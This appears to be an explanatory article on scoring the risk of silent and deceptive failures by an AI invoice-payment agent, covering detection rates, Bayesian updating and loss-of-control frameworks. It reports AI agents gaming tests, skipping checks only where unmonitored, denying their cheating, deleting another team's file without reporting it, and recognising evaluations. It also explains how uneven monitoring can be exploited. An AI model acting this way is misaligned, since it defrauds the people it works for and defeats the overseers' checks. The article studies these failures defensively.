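A mistake shared by 170 apps is hard to include in a frequency estimate, because it could count as one failure or as 170. The average loss might be the same either way, but the apps fail together, so a company that treated them as independent would badly underestimate its losses in its worst month.

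In another case, the consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Anyone could have looked up the references, but the errors were found only after publication, by an academic outside the firm who had reason to check.

The 152 cases make up 22% of the incidents, but Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe only what was reported, not how often agents fail unnoticed. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a study of the systems that run AI models for users, describes a similar bias in companies' internal records. Engineers build monitoring to detect loud failures, so these dominate the issue trackers and incident reports that a team might use to estimate an occurrence rating.

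The best field data on how long silent failures last still come from Wu's incidents, which went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file that the system used for control signals. The system then answered every message with a code that another component removed, so the user received nothing. In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive kept failing. The operating system had also blocked the diagnostic tools, and their empty output made it look as if nothing was wrong.

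If a wrong bank account in the invoice agent's supplier file cost $5,000 a day, the loss would be about $2,700 after 13 hours and $300,000 after 60 days.

Sixty-seven of the checks in Wu's system had also failed silently. They had been running empty code for months, so they always passed. Wu discovered this when a new check failed to catch a planted violation. An estimate of d based on the number of checks in place would have been far too optimistic.

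### Scoring the wrong amount

We can use the measured rates to compare how different scoring methods treat the same silent failure. Suppose the company can catch wrong amounts either with the agent's own flags, at the rates in Kraishan's experiment, or with its usual monitor, which has a d of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 1%. In both cases, staff hold and check every flagged payment.

| Method | Agent's own flags | Usual monitor |
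|---|---|---|
| RPN | 125 | 125 |
| Action Priority | Low | Low |
| AIVSS-type score | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Expected uncaught loss per month | $8,240 | $8,000 |
| Expected loss plus staff time for all flags | $62,000 | $10,200 |
| Bayesian estimate of wrong amounts per 10,000 | 18 | 18 |

Only the row with staff time shows that one option costs six times as much as the other. The detection rating D is 5 for both because it depends only on how many failures the company catches. An agent that flagged every invoice would get a D of 1, which would lower the RPN to 25.

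The AIVSS-type score assumes a base of 5.0, other agent factors that add up to 6, complete logs, the default threat multiplier and a partial control. Complete logs give an opacity of 0, since anyone who looked could trace the wrong payment. But a traceable failure can still go unnoticed if nobody has a reason to look. Without credit for the control, the score would be 7.9, which is High, and even a very noisy control can lower the rating to Medium. The score stays the same whether the agent misreads 20 amounts a month or 200.

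A separate limit on hidden failures is more useful for large errors than for ordinary ones. A company whose agent makes payments could assume that the agent has misread an amount and nobody has flagged it, then estimate how much money could leave the account. An extra safeguard is probably not worth the trouble for a $1,000 error. But if a misplaced decimal point could turn a $2,000 payment into $200,000, a cap on payments made without approval would limit the loss, however rare such errors are.

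The Bayesian estimate combines the 12 wrong amounts that staff confirm with the prior from the previous section, which has a mean of five failures per 10,000 invoices. Priors with means of 50 and 0.5 would give about 21 and eight per 10,000, so the highest estimate is less than three times the lowest. For the skipped fraud checks, the highest estimate from the same three priors was 17 times the lowest. The prior affects the estimate much less when a company catches silent failures fairly often.

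However, to confirm 12 errors from the agent's own flags, staff would have to check almost 2,700 payments. If the company tried to avoid this work by subtracting the expected number of false alarms, the estimate would be worthless. Assuming a false alarm rate of 26.7% instead of 26.8% would give an estimate of 51 wrong amounts per 10,000, and assuming 26.9% would give minus 11.

### Which inputs a company can measure

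The false alarm rate is the easiest input to measure because correct invoices are plentiful. A test on 1,000 invoices known to be correct would measure a rate of 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points, but the invoices should come from many suppliers. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested agents that extract data from technical datasheets, found no false alarms in 207 results. If those results had been independent, the rate would probably be below 1.4%. Many were related, so the paper put the upper limit at 4% or about 11%, depending on how it grouped them. At 4%, the invoice company could face 400 false alarms a month.

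To measure d, the company can plant wrong amounts in copies of real invoices. About 100 would give an estimate within ten percentage points. These errors shouldn't be tailored to the monitor. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* reports that its detector found every planted failure, but notes that this was guaranteed, because the planted faults removed exactly the tools whose use the detector checked. The detector would have missed an agent that used the right tools on the wrong document. The company should therefore copy errors that its auditors have found, and include some that its monitor wasn't designed to catch.

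Once the company has measured d, it can calculate its agent's failure frequency from confirmed catches. It shouldn't use a rate from another study instead. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 agent runs, or 17%, but on security-focused tasks. That rate is more than 80 times the invoice agent's and has little bearing on how often the invoice agent misreads an amount.

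The remaining inputs are the harm per uncaught error and, for faults that persist, the time until someone finds them. A monthly audit of a random sample of paid invoices would provide some evidence on both. It would also show whether uncaught errors are larger than caught ones, which planted errors can't show.

A company that has these measurements can score a known silent failure by adding its expected uncaught loss to the cost of running the monitor, with no extra penalty for silence. This works because a misread invoice amount is as easy to detect in normal use as in a test, so a detection rate from a realistic test should hold until the invoices, the model or the monitor changes.

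It works only for failures the company has thought to list. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would have fully prevented none of them. In 13 cases, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of failures of the same kind. In 12 of the 15, no check had ever covered the cause. A high d for misread amounts is therefore no reason to assume a high d for a new kind of mistake by the agent.

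## Deceptive failures: when detection depends on the agent

The invoice agent misreads amounts in the same way whether or not anyone is checking, but it may skip the fraud check only when it expects nobody to look. In that case, the detection probability d depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the monitor, and a test could give a d of 0.9 for a failure that nobody ever catches in practice.

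Suppose the company starts comparing the agent's reports with the fraud log, and this reveals every skipped check on an invoice that the log covers. The log covers 9,000 of the 10,000 monthly invoices. The share of skipped checks that the company catches is then

d = w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

where w is the share of invoices the company watches (here 0.9), a is the rate of skipped checks on watched invoices, and b is the rate on unwatched ones. If the two rates are equal, d is 0.9. If the agent skips checks ten times as often on unwatched invoices, d is 0.47, and if it skips them only there, d is 0. The monitor is equally good in every case.

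### Failures concentrated where nobody looks

The expected-loss formula multiplies the number of failures by the average share that goes uncaught, which assumes that failures are no more common on unwatched invoices than on watched ones. If the agent skips ten checks a month and a tenth of invoices are unwatched, the formula predicts one uncaught failure. But if all ten skipped checks fall among the 1,000 unwatched invoices, ten go uncaught. At $50,000 each, the loss is $500,000 instead of the predicted $50,000.

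The exact formula has an extra term:

uncaught failures = n × (average failure rate × average chance of escape + covariance)

The covariance measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together across invoices. Here it is 0.0009, which adds nine failures to the one predicted. It can also be negative, for example if the company concentrated its monitoring on the riskiest suppliers and the agent did not respond to it. Most failures would then occur where the company was monitoring, and the simple product would overstate the loss.

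The company can't calculate the covariance from the failures it catches, since none of those come from unwatched invoices. It can review some of the unwatched invoices afterwards. A thorough review of 100 of them would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten skipped checks, compared with about 10% for 100 invoices drawn from the whole month. The company can also choose at random which invoices to watch. If the agent can't tell which invoices are watched, a and b are equal on average and the simple product works again.

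### How often agents cheat

Most current figures on dishonest behaviour show how often agents cheat in tests, which helps to estimate the frequency of failures but not d. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers 20 models on reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks while violating its intent. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was using and finished without filing a report.

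The highest of these rates is almost 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model could matter more to the invoice company than any monitor. But the company shouldn't expect a 0.8% rate to mean 80 skipped checks a month across 10,000 invoices, because Gray Swan designs its scenarios to find out whether agents cheat, and many invoices may give an agent no reason to. Gray Swan's figures also include rule-breaking that the agent neither hides nor misreports, which isn't deceptive.

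The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it checked. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system without breaking the rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate among five models, at 7.8%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats these rates as lower bounds. AISI tested its AI monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified, but the monitor may miss others.

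AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Some of the models may have misunderstood the rules, so some denials may not have been deceptive. Either way, the invoice company can't measure d by asking the agent whether it made the fraud check.

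Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. AISI's rate for the later Opus 4.7 was 9.1%. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the goals in GPT-5's instructions also significantly influenced how deceptively it behaved. A company that told its invoice agent that only clearing the queue mattered might therefore cause it to skip more checks.

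METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope) and for deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions), and 25 cases (57%) involve both. That share may not hold for all such incidents, because successful concealment keeps an incident off the list, while publicity may favour the more dramatic cases.

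Scoring an incident this way requires judging what the agent knew. Anthropic does this by examining what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how similar runs turned out. It treats the written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The judgment is worth making because a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead. A clearer instruction might stop the invoice company's agent from skipping a check by accident, but it would do little to stop the agent from skipping one deliberately.

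### Cheating that spreads

Cheating by one agent can also make others more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If each of the 256 had an independent 2% chance of cheating, about five would cheat on average, and almost never more than a dozen. When cheating spreads, the average number of cheaters is higher and the worst case is much worse.

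Catching the first cheat may not stop cheating from spreading. Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

The expected-loss formula counts a caught failure as harmless, which is wrong if other agents can read about it. If every three skipped checks, caught or not, led to one more on average, each original case would become 1.5 cases in total. When a company with several invoice agents blocks a payment, it should therefore also consider keeping the rejected work out of the agents' shared records.

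### Recognising a test

An agent can behave better under observation only if it can tell when someone is observing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that said it did. Given one transcript of each kind, the models scored the test transcript higher between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest model was best at telling the two kinds apart.

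These figures measure how well models can recognize something when researchers ask them about it directly. They don't show how often a model would consider the question on its own, or whether it would act differently. The invoice company needs the difference between a and b, which a recognition score doesn't provide.

Research is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that studies have linked models' spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. Other researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, which changed how often models complied with harmful requests. This is better evidence than a correlation, because a prompt that looks like a test may also be more obviously harmful.

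However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues showing that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Telling agents that they are being monitored may also have little effect. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), doing so generally reduced collusion only slightly. Collusion increased in one condition, where the agents were implicitly encouraged to collude and told that their thoughts would be monitored.

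A model that recognizes a test can even look worse in it than it is in use. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly identifies an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. The company therefore can't correct a test result by lowering d by a standard amount.

There is some direct evidence that a model may consider the consequences of its behaviour during training. While reviewing transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might change future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). Nobody had prompted it, and the test environments didn't mention training. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning.

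To protect a bad goal from training, a model would need to reason in a similar way. But in Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting matched its developers' intentions. "Occasionally" is also too vague a frequency for a company to put into a formula. The finding belongs in the prior because it makes strategic deception more plausible than if no model had ever reasoned like this.

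### Blind audits

A blind audit measures d directly. Researchers give a model a hidden objective, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues in which three of four blinded teams found a hidden reward-hacking objective. This gives a d of 0.75, but with only four teams the 95% range is about 0.19 to 0.99.

Access to the model's internals seems to matter for detection. In another study that *AuditBench* cites, auditors who could see only inputs and outputs couldn't reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five techniques with the same limit, and none detected a hidden loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served.

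Precise detection rates are hard to get from blind audits because a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used ten models and one team of auditors, does not estimate a detection rate for this reason. Several techniques looked promising after the game, but by then the researchers trying them knew which models were underperforming. A d based on that later analysis would probably be too high.

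False alarms are also common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read a model's answers and either described a hidden quirk or concluded that there was none. For a Llama model with no planted quirk, the auditor correctly concluded that there was none in about half of its attempts under two prompts, but in only 8% under a prompt that forbade the model to deny having goals. The auditor usually described a vague goal of increasing user engagement, which one could attribute to most models.

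Suppose the invoice company initially put the chance that its agent was deceptive at 5%, then hired an auditor with a d of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 50%. An alarm would raise that chance to only 7.3%, and a clean verdict would lower it to 2.6%. The company can therefore conclude little from a d of 0.75 until it also knows the false alarm rate. The two rates used here come from different auditors and models, so combining them is only an illustration.

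### What a passed test is worth

The company can do the same calculation for an ordinary test, starting from the same 5% prior. Suppose a deceptive agent passes the test 90% of the time and an honest one always passes. After one pass,

probability of deception = 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 1) = 4.5%

Passing ten independent tests would lower the probability to 1.8%, because a deceptive agent has only a 35% chance of passing all ten (0.9 to the tenth power). Bringing the probability below 1% would take 16 tests. But if the ten tests have the same blind spot, an agent that passes the first will pass the other nine, and the probability stays at 4.5%.

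Real test suites are probably in between. If the company thinks the tests are equally likely to be independent or to have the same blind spot, ten passes lower the probability to about 3.2%. Passing ten tests written by one team in one format should lower it less than passing ten tests that differ in who wrote them and in how closely they resemble real work.

One better test can provide more evidence than ten weak ones. If a deceptive agent passed it only 20% of the time, one pass would lower the probability that an agent is deceptive from 5% to 1.0%. But if a deceptive agent always recognised tests and behaved well in them, the estimate would stay at 5% however many tests it passed.

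To turn these probabilities into an expected loss, suppose that a deceptive agent would skip ten checks a month on unwatched invoices, at a total cost of $500,000. The table also includes a lower and a higher prior:

| Prior | After one pass, or ten with the same blind spot | Expected monthly loss | After ten independent passes | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | $4,500 | 0.35% | $1,800 |
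| 5% | 4.5% | $22,600 | 1.8% | $9,000 |
| 20% | 18.4% | $91,800 | 8.0% | $40,100 |

The assumption that an honest agent always passes matters mainly when an agent fails. Under that assumption, one failure proves deception. If honest agents failed 1% of the time by mistake, a failure would raise the probability of deception from 5% to about 34%, which is enough to justify investigating the agent but not to conclude that it is deceptive.

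### Good marks from a deceptive agent

When a risk score adds up its factors, low ratings on some can offset a high rating for difficulty of detection, and a deceptive agent can get those low ratings by hiding its failures. Suppose a company adds five ratings from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk: severity, past incidents, supplier complaints, failed tests and difficulty of detection. An honest agent with visible errors might get 9 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 2 = 26. An agent that hid the same errors might get 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 22, so the company would consider it safer.

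Giving detection more weight would reverse the order, but it would also penalise an honest agent whose work is hard to check. It would be better to stop treating the three low ratings as independent signs of low risk, because all of them could have the same cause. AIVSS has a related weakness, since an agent with complete logs gets no points for opacity even if nobody reads the logs.

An FMEA detection rating (D) depends on where the company measured detection. The comparison with the fraud log catches every skipped check on watched invoices, so a team that looked only at those invoices would give a D of 1. With a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 2, the Action Priority is Low and the RPN is 18. On unwatched invoices D is 10, which makes the priority High and the RPN 180. The company should list the two situations as separate failure modes, because an average D would describe neither.

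A separate limit on hidden failures works better for deceptive failures than for ordinary mistakes, because the company can assume the worst case instead of estimating d, as long as its other barriers don't rely on the agent's reports.

### Risk modelling and loss of control

In its FMEA example of a deceptive AI system, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* rates occurrence only as low but non-zero, a description that fits both 1 and 2. With severity and detection both rated 10, an occurrence of 1 gives an RPN of 100 and a Low Action Priority, while an occurrence of 2 gives an RPN of 200 and a High Action Priority.

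The same review recommends a method that suits deception better than FMEA does. Analysts write out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, estimate the likelihood of each, and account for dependencies between them. For the invoice agent, the steps might be that the agent tends to skip checks, it recognises that an invoice is unwatched, the invoice is fraudulent, and no person stops the payment. Detection has no separate rating, and its probability depends on the earlier steps, which prevents the error of multiplying averages.

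The review also finds that five other industries, including nuclear power and aviation, all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. According to the review, such guarantees are hard to give for AI models because the models are opaque. The invoice company can avoid part of this problem by putting the guarantee in its payment software, which its engineers can inspect, instead of in the agent.

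In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that write code inside the company that develops them. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They did not use FMEA, arguing that it lists the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that arise from how components interact. For example, a monitor and a response procedure can each work as designed, but the response comes too late because the monitor takes 30 minutes to report.

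They also rejected numerical estimates for loss of control. Nobody has established a way to divide the path to such an event into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to provide reliable inputs.

Their argument is convincing for that subject but weaker for the invoice agent, because a company can divide a fraudulent payment into steps and has records of fraud from before it used an agent. Their objection to FMEA also has little to do with the detection rating, so improving that rating would not answer it. Carlucci and colleagues don't assign a score. They check about 50 requirements against public evidence and label each one evidenced, violated or unknown. This avoids false precision, but the labels don't show which unknown matters most. They also acknowledge that other analysts could plausibly have identified different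 hazards.

### How reports word what they may have missed

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how the model was tested, records that the outside reviewer Apollo Research did not give a verdict on the model's alignment. Apollo had received an early version on 24 January and another two days later. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes the card and notes that Apollo gave the model's awareness of being tested as a reason. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) explains that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo considered its own tests unreliable.

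"We could not assess this" should affect a risk score differently from "we found nothing". A clean result from a working test would have lowered the 5% estimate, but a test that a deceptive model would always pass leaves it at 5%. Summarising both results as "no evidence of misalignment" would hide the difference. Apollo's refusal was therefore more informative than another pass would have been, although it isn't evidence that the model was deceptive.

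OpenAI reports that by the end of one training process, a model's reasoning about how its developers might be testing or rewarding it had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment test. Reporting only the percentage of runs in which the model mentioned a test would understate this uncertainty.

AISI writes that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating by models. This statement would be true however many cheats AISI had missed, because it would not know about them. AISI acknowledges the statement's limits, and its description of its checks is more useful. Its staff read the transcripts by hand and estimated how often the automated monitor misses known cases.

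Readers could score the risk if a report stated how many runs the testers examined, how many planted cases the same method found, and how often the model seemed to recognise a test. "No deception in 1,000 runs" does not establish d. If the method had found 15 of 20 planted cases, the corrected rule of three would put the rate of deception below about 0.4%, but only for behaviour in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls test awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument" and reports a measurement of it alongside its main results.

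Outside reviewers also have trouble finding out who would act on a bad result. Carlucci and colleagues combined several developers' safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports into one description of a typical company. The documents covered monitoring and access controls fairly well, but they didn't specify who carries out the catastrophic risk assessment or who can pause or restrict a deployment. Developers may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly, but an outsider can't tell whether a higher risk score would lead to any action.

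### A score that nothing could lower

Treating undetectable failures as high risks can make a score unfalsifiable, because if a clean record counts as a sign of good concealment, no evidence can lower the score. Anyone can then put an imagined failure at the top of the list. For example, someone at the invoice company could suggest that the agent secretly favours one supplier. The draft car-industry rule assigns an occurrence of 10 when the frequency is unknown, so a severe failure that nobody can detect gets an RPN of 1,000, and five such suggestions would push every measured failure off the first page of the list.

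This objection holds for the RPN, but it applies less to a Bayesian estimate. A pass can raise the probability of deception only if deceptive agents pass more often than honest ones. This could happen if, for example, honest agents make small mistakes that deceptive agents take care to avoid in tests. But the company would have to state that assumption in advance, and the effect might be small. If honest agents passed 95% of the time and deceptive ones 99%, a pass would raise the probability of deception from 5% to only 5.2%.

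The company can also require a mechanism and a prior probability before it scores a failure. For skipped checks, it can point to measured cheating rates and to models that recognise tests. For the favoured supplier, someone would have to explain how the agent acquired the preference. The prior also has to cover the whole group of suggested failures. If the company thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is deceptive in one of 50 equally likely and mutually exclusive ways, each gets 0.1%, so inventing more of them doesn't increase the total. People will still disagree about the 5%, and they may give a mechanism too high a prior because it makes a good story.

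Reporting a range makes that disagreement visible. In the table above, the expected loss runs from $1,800 to $91,800 a month. That range is too wide to rank the failure, but it may be enough to decide whether to buy a control. A control that prevented the whole loss would be worth buying at $1,000 a month and not at $100,000, whichever estimate is right. The company needs to settle on a prior or look for better evidence only if the price falls within the range.

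Limiting the harm lowers the risk score even without evidence that the agent is honest. If the payment software held every unwatched invoice above $1,000 until a person approved it, the company could lose at most $10,000 through ten skipped checks, instead of $500,000. With a 5% prior, the expected loss would fall from $25,000 to at most $500 a month. Staff would have to approve more payments, though, and suppliers may wait longer for their money. The company would also need a cap on the monthly total, because 1,000 fraudulent invoices of $1,000 each could still cost it $1 million.

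The remaining response is to name in advance the evidence that would change the estimate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into programming tasks so that software can reliably identify any agent that takes them. This removes most of the doubt about whether the testers missed something, but an agent might still recognise the test. Carlucci and colleagues turn each unknown into a specific disclosure that a developer could make. Højmark and Newman want evaluators to search the records of a model's training, where the model's reasoning about how to influence that training would matter most.

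For the invoice agent, the best evidence would come from work it has already done. Suppose the company reviewed all 1,000 unwatched invoices from last month, using a method that finds 90% of skipped checks, and found none. If a deceptive agent would have skipped just one check, the probability of deception would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. If it would have skipped ten, the probability would be practically zero. The agent can't change how it handled those invoices, so recognizing the review as a test wouldn't help it, provided that it didn't expect the review and couldn't alter the records.

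The objection still holds for an agent that would behave well for years and then cause one very large loss. Reviewing past payments can't reveal a failure that hasn't happened yet, and tests would help only if the agent didn't recognise some of them as tests. The most dependable way to lower such an agent's score is to limit what it can do in a single day.
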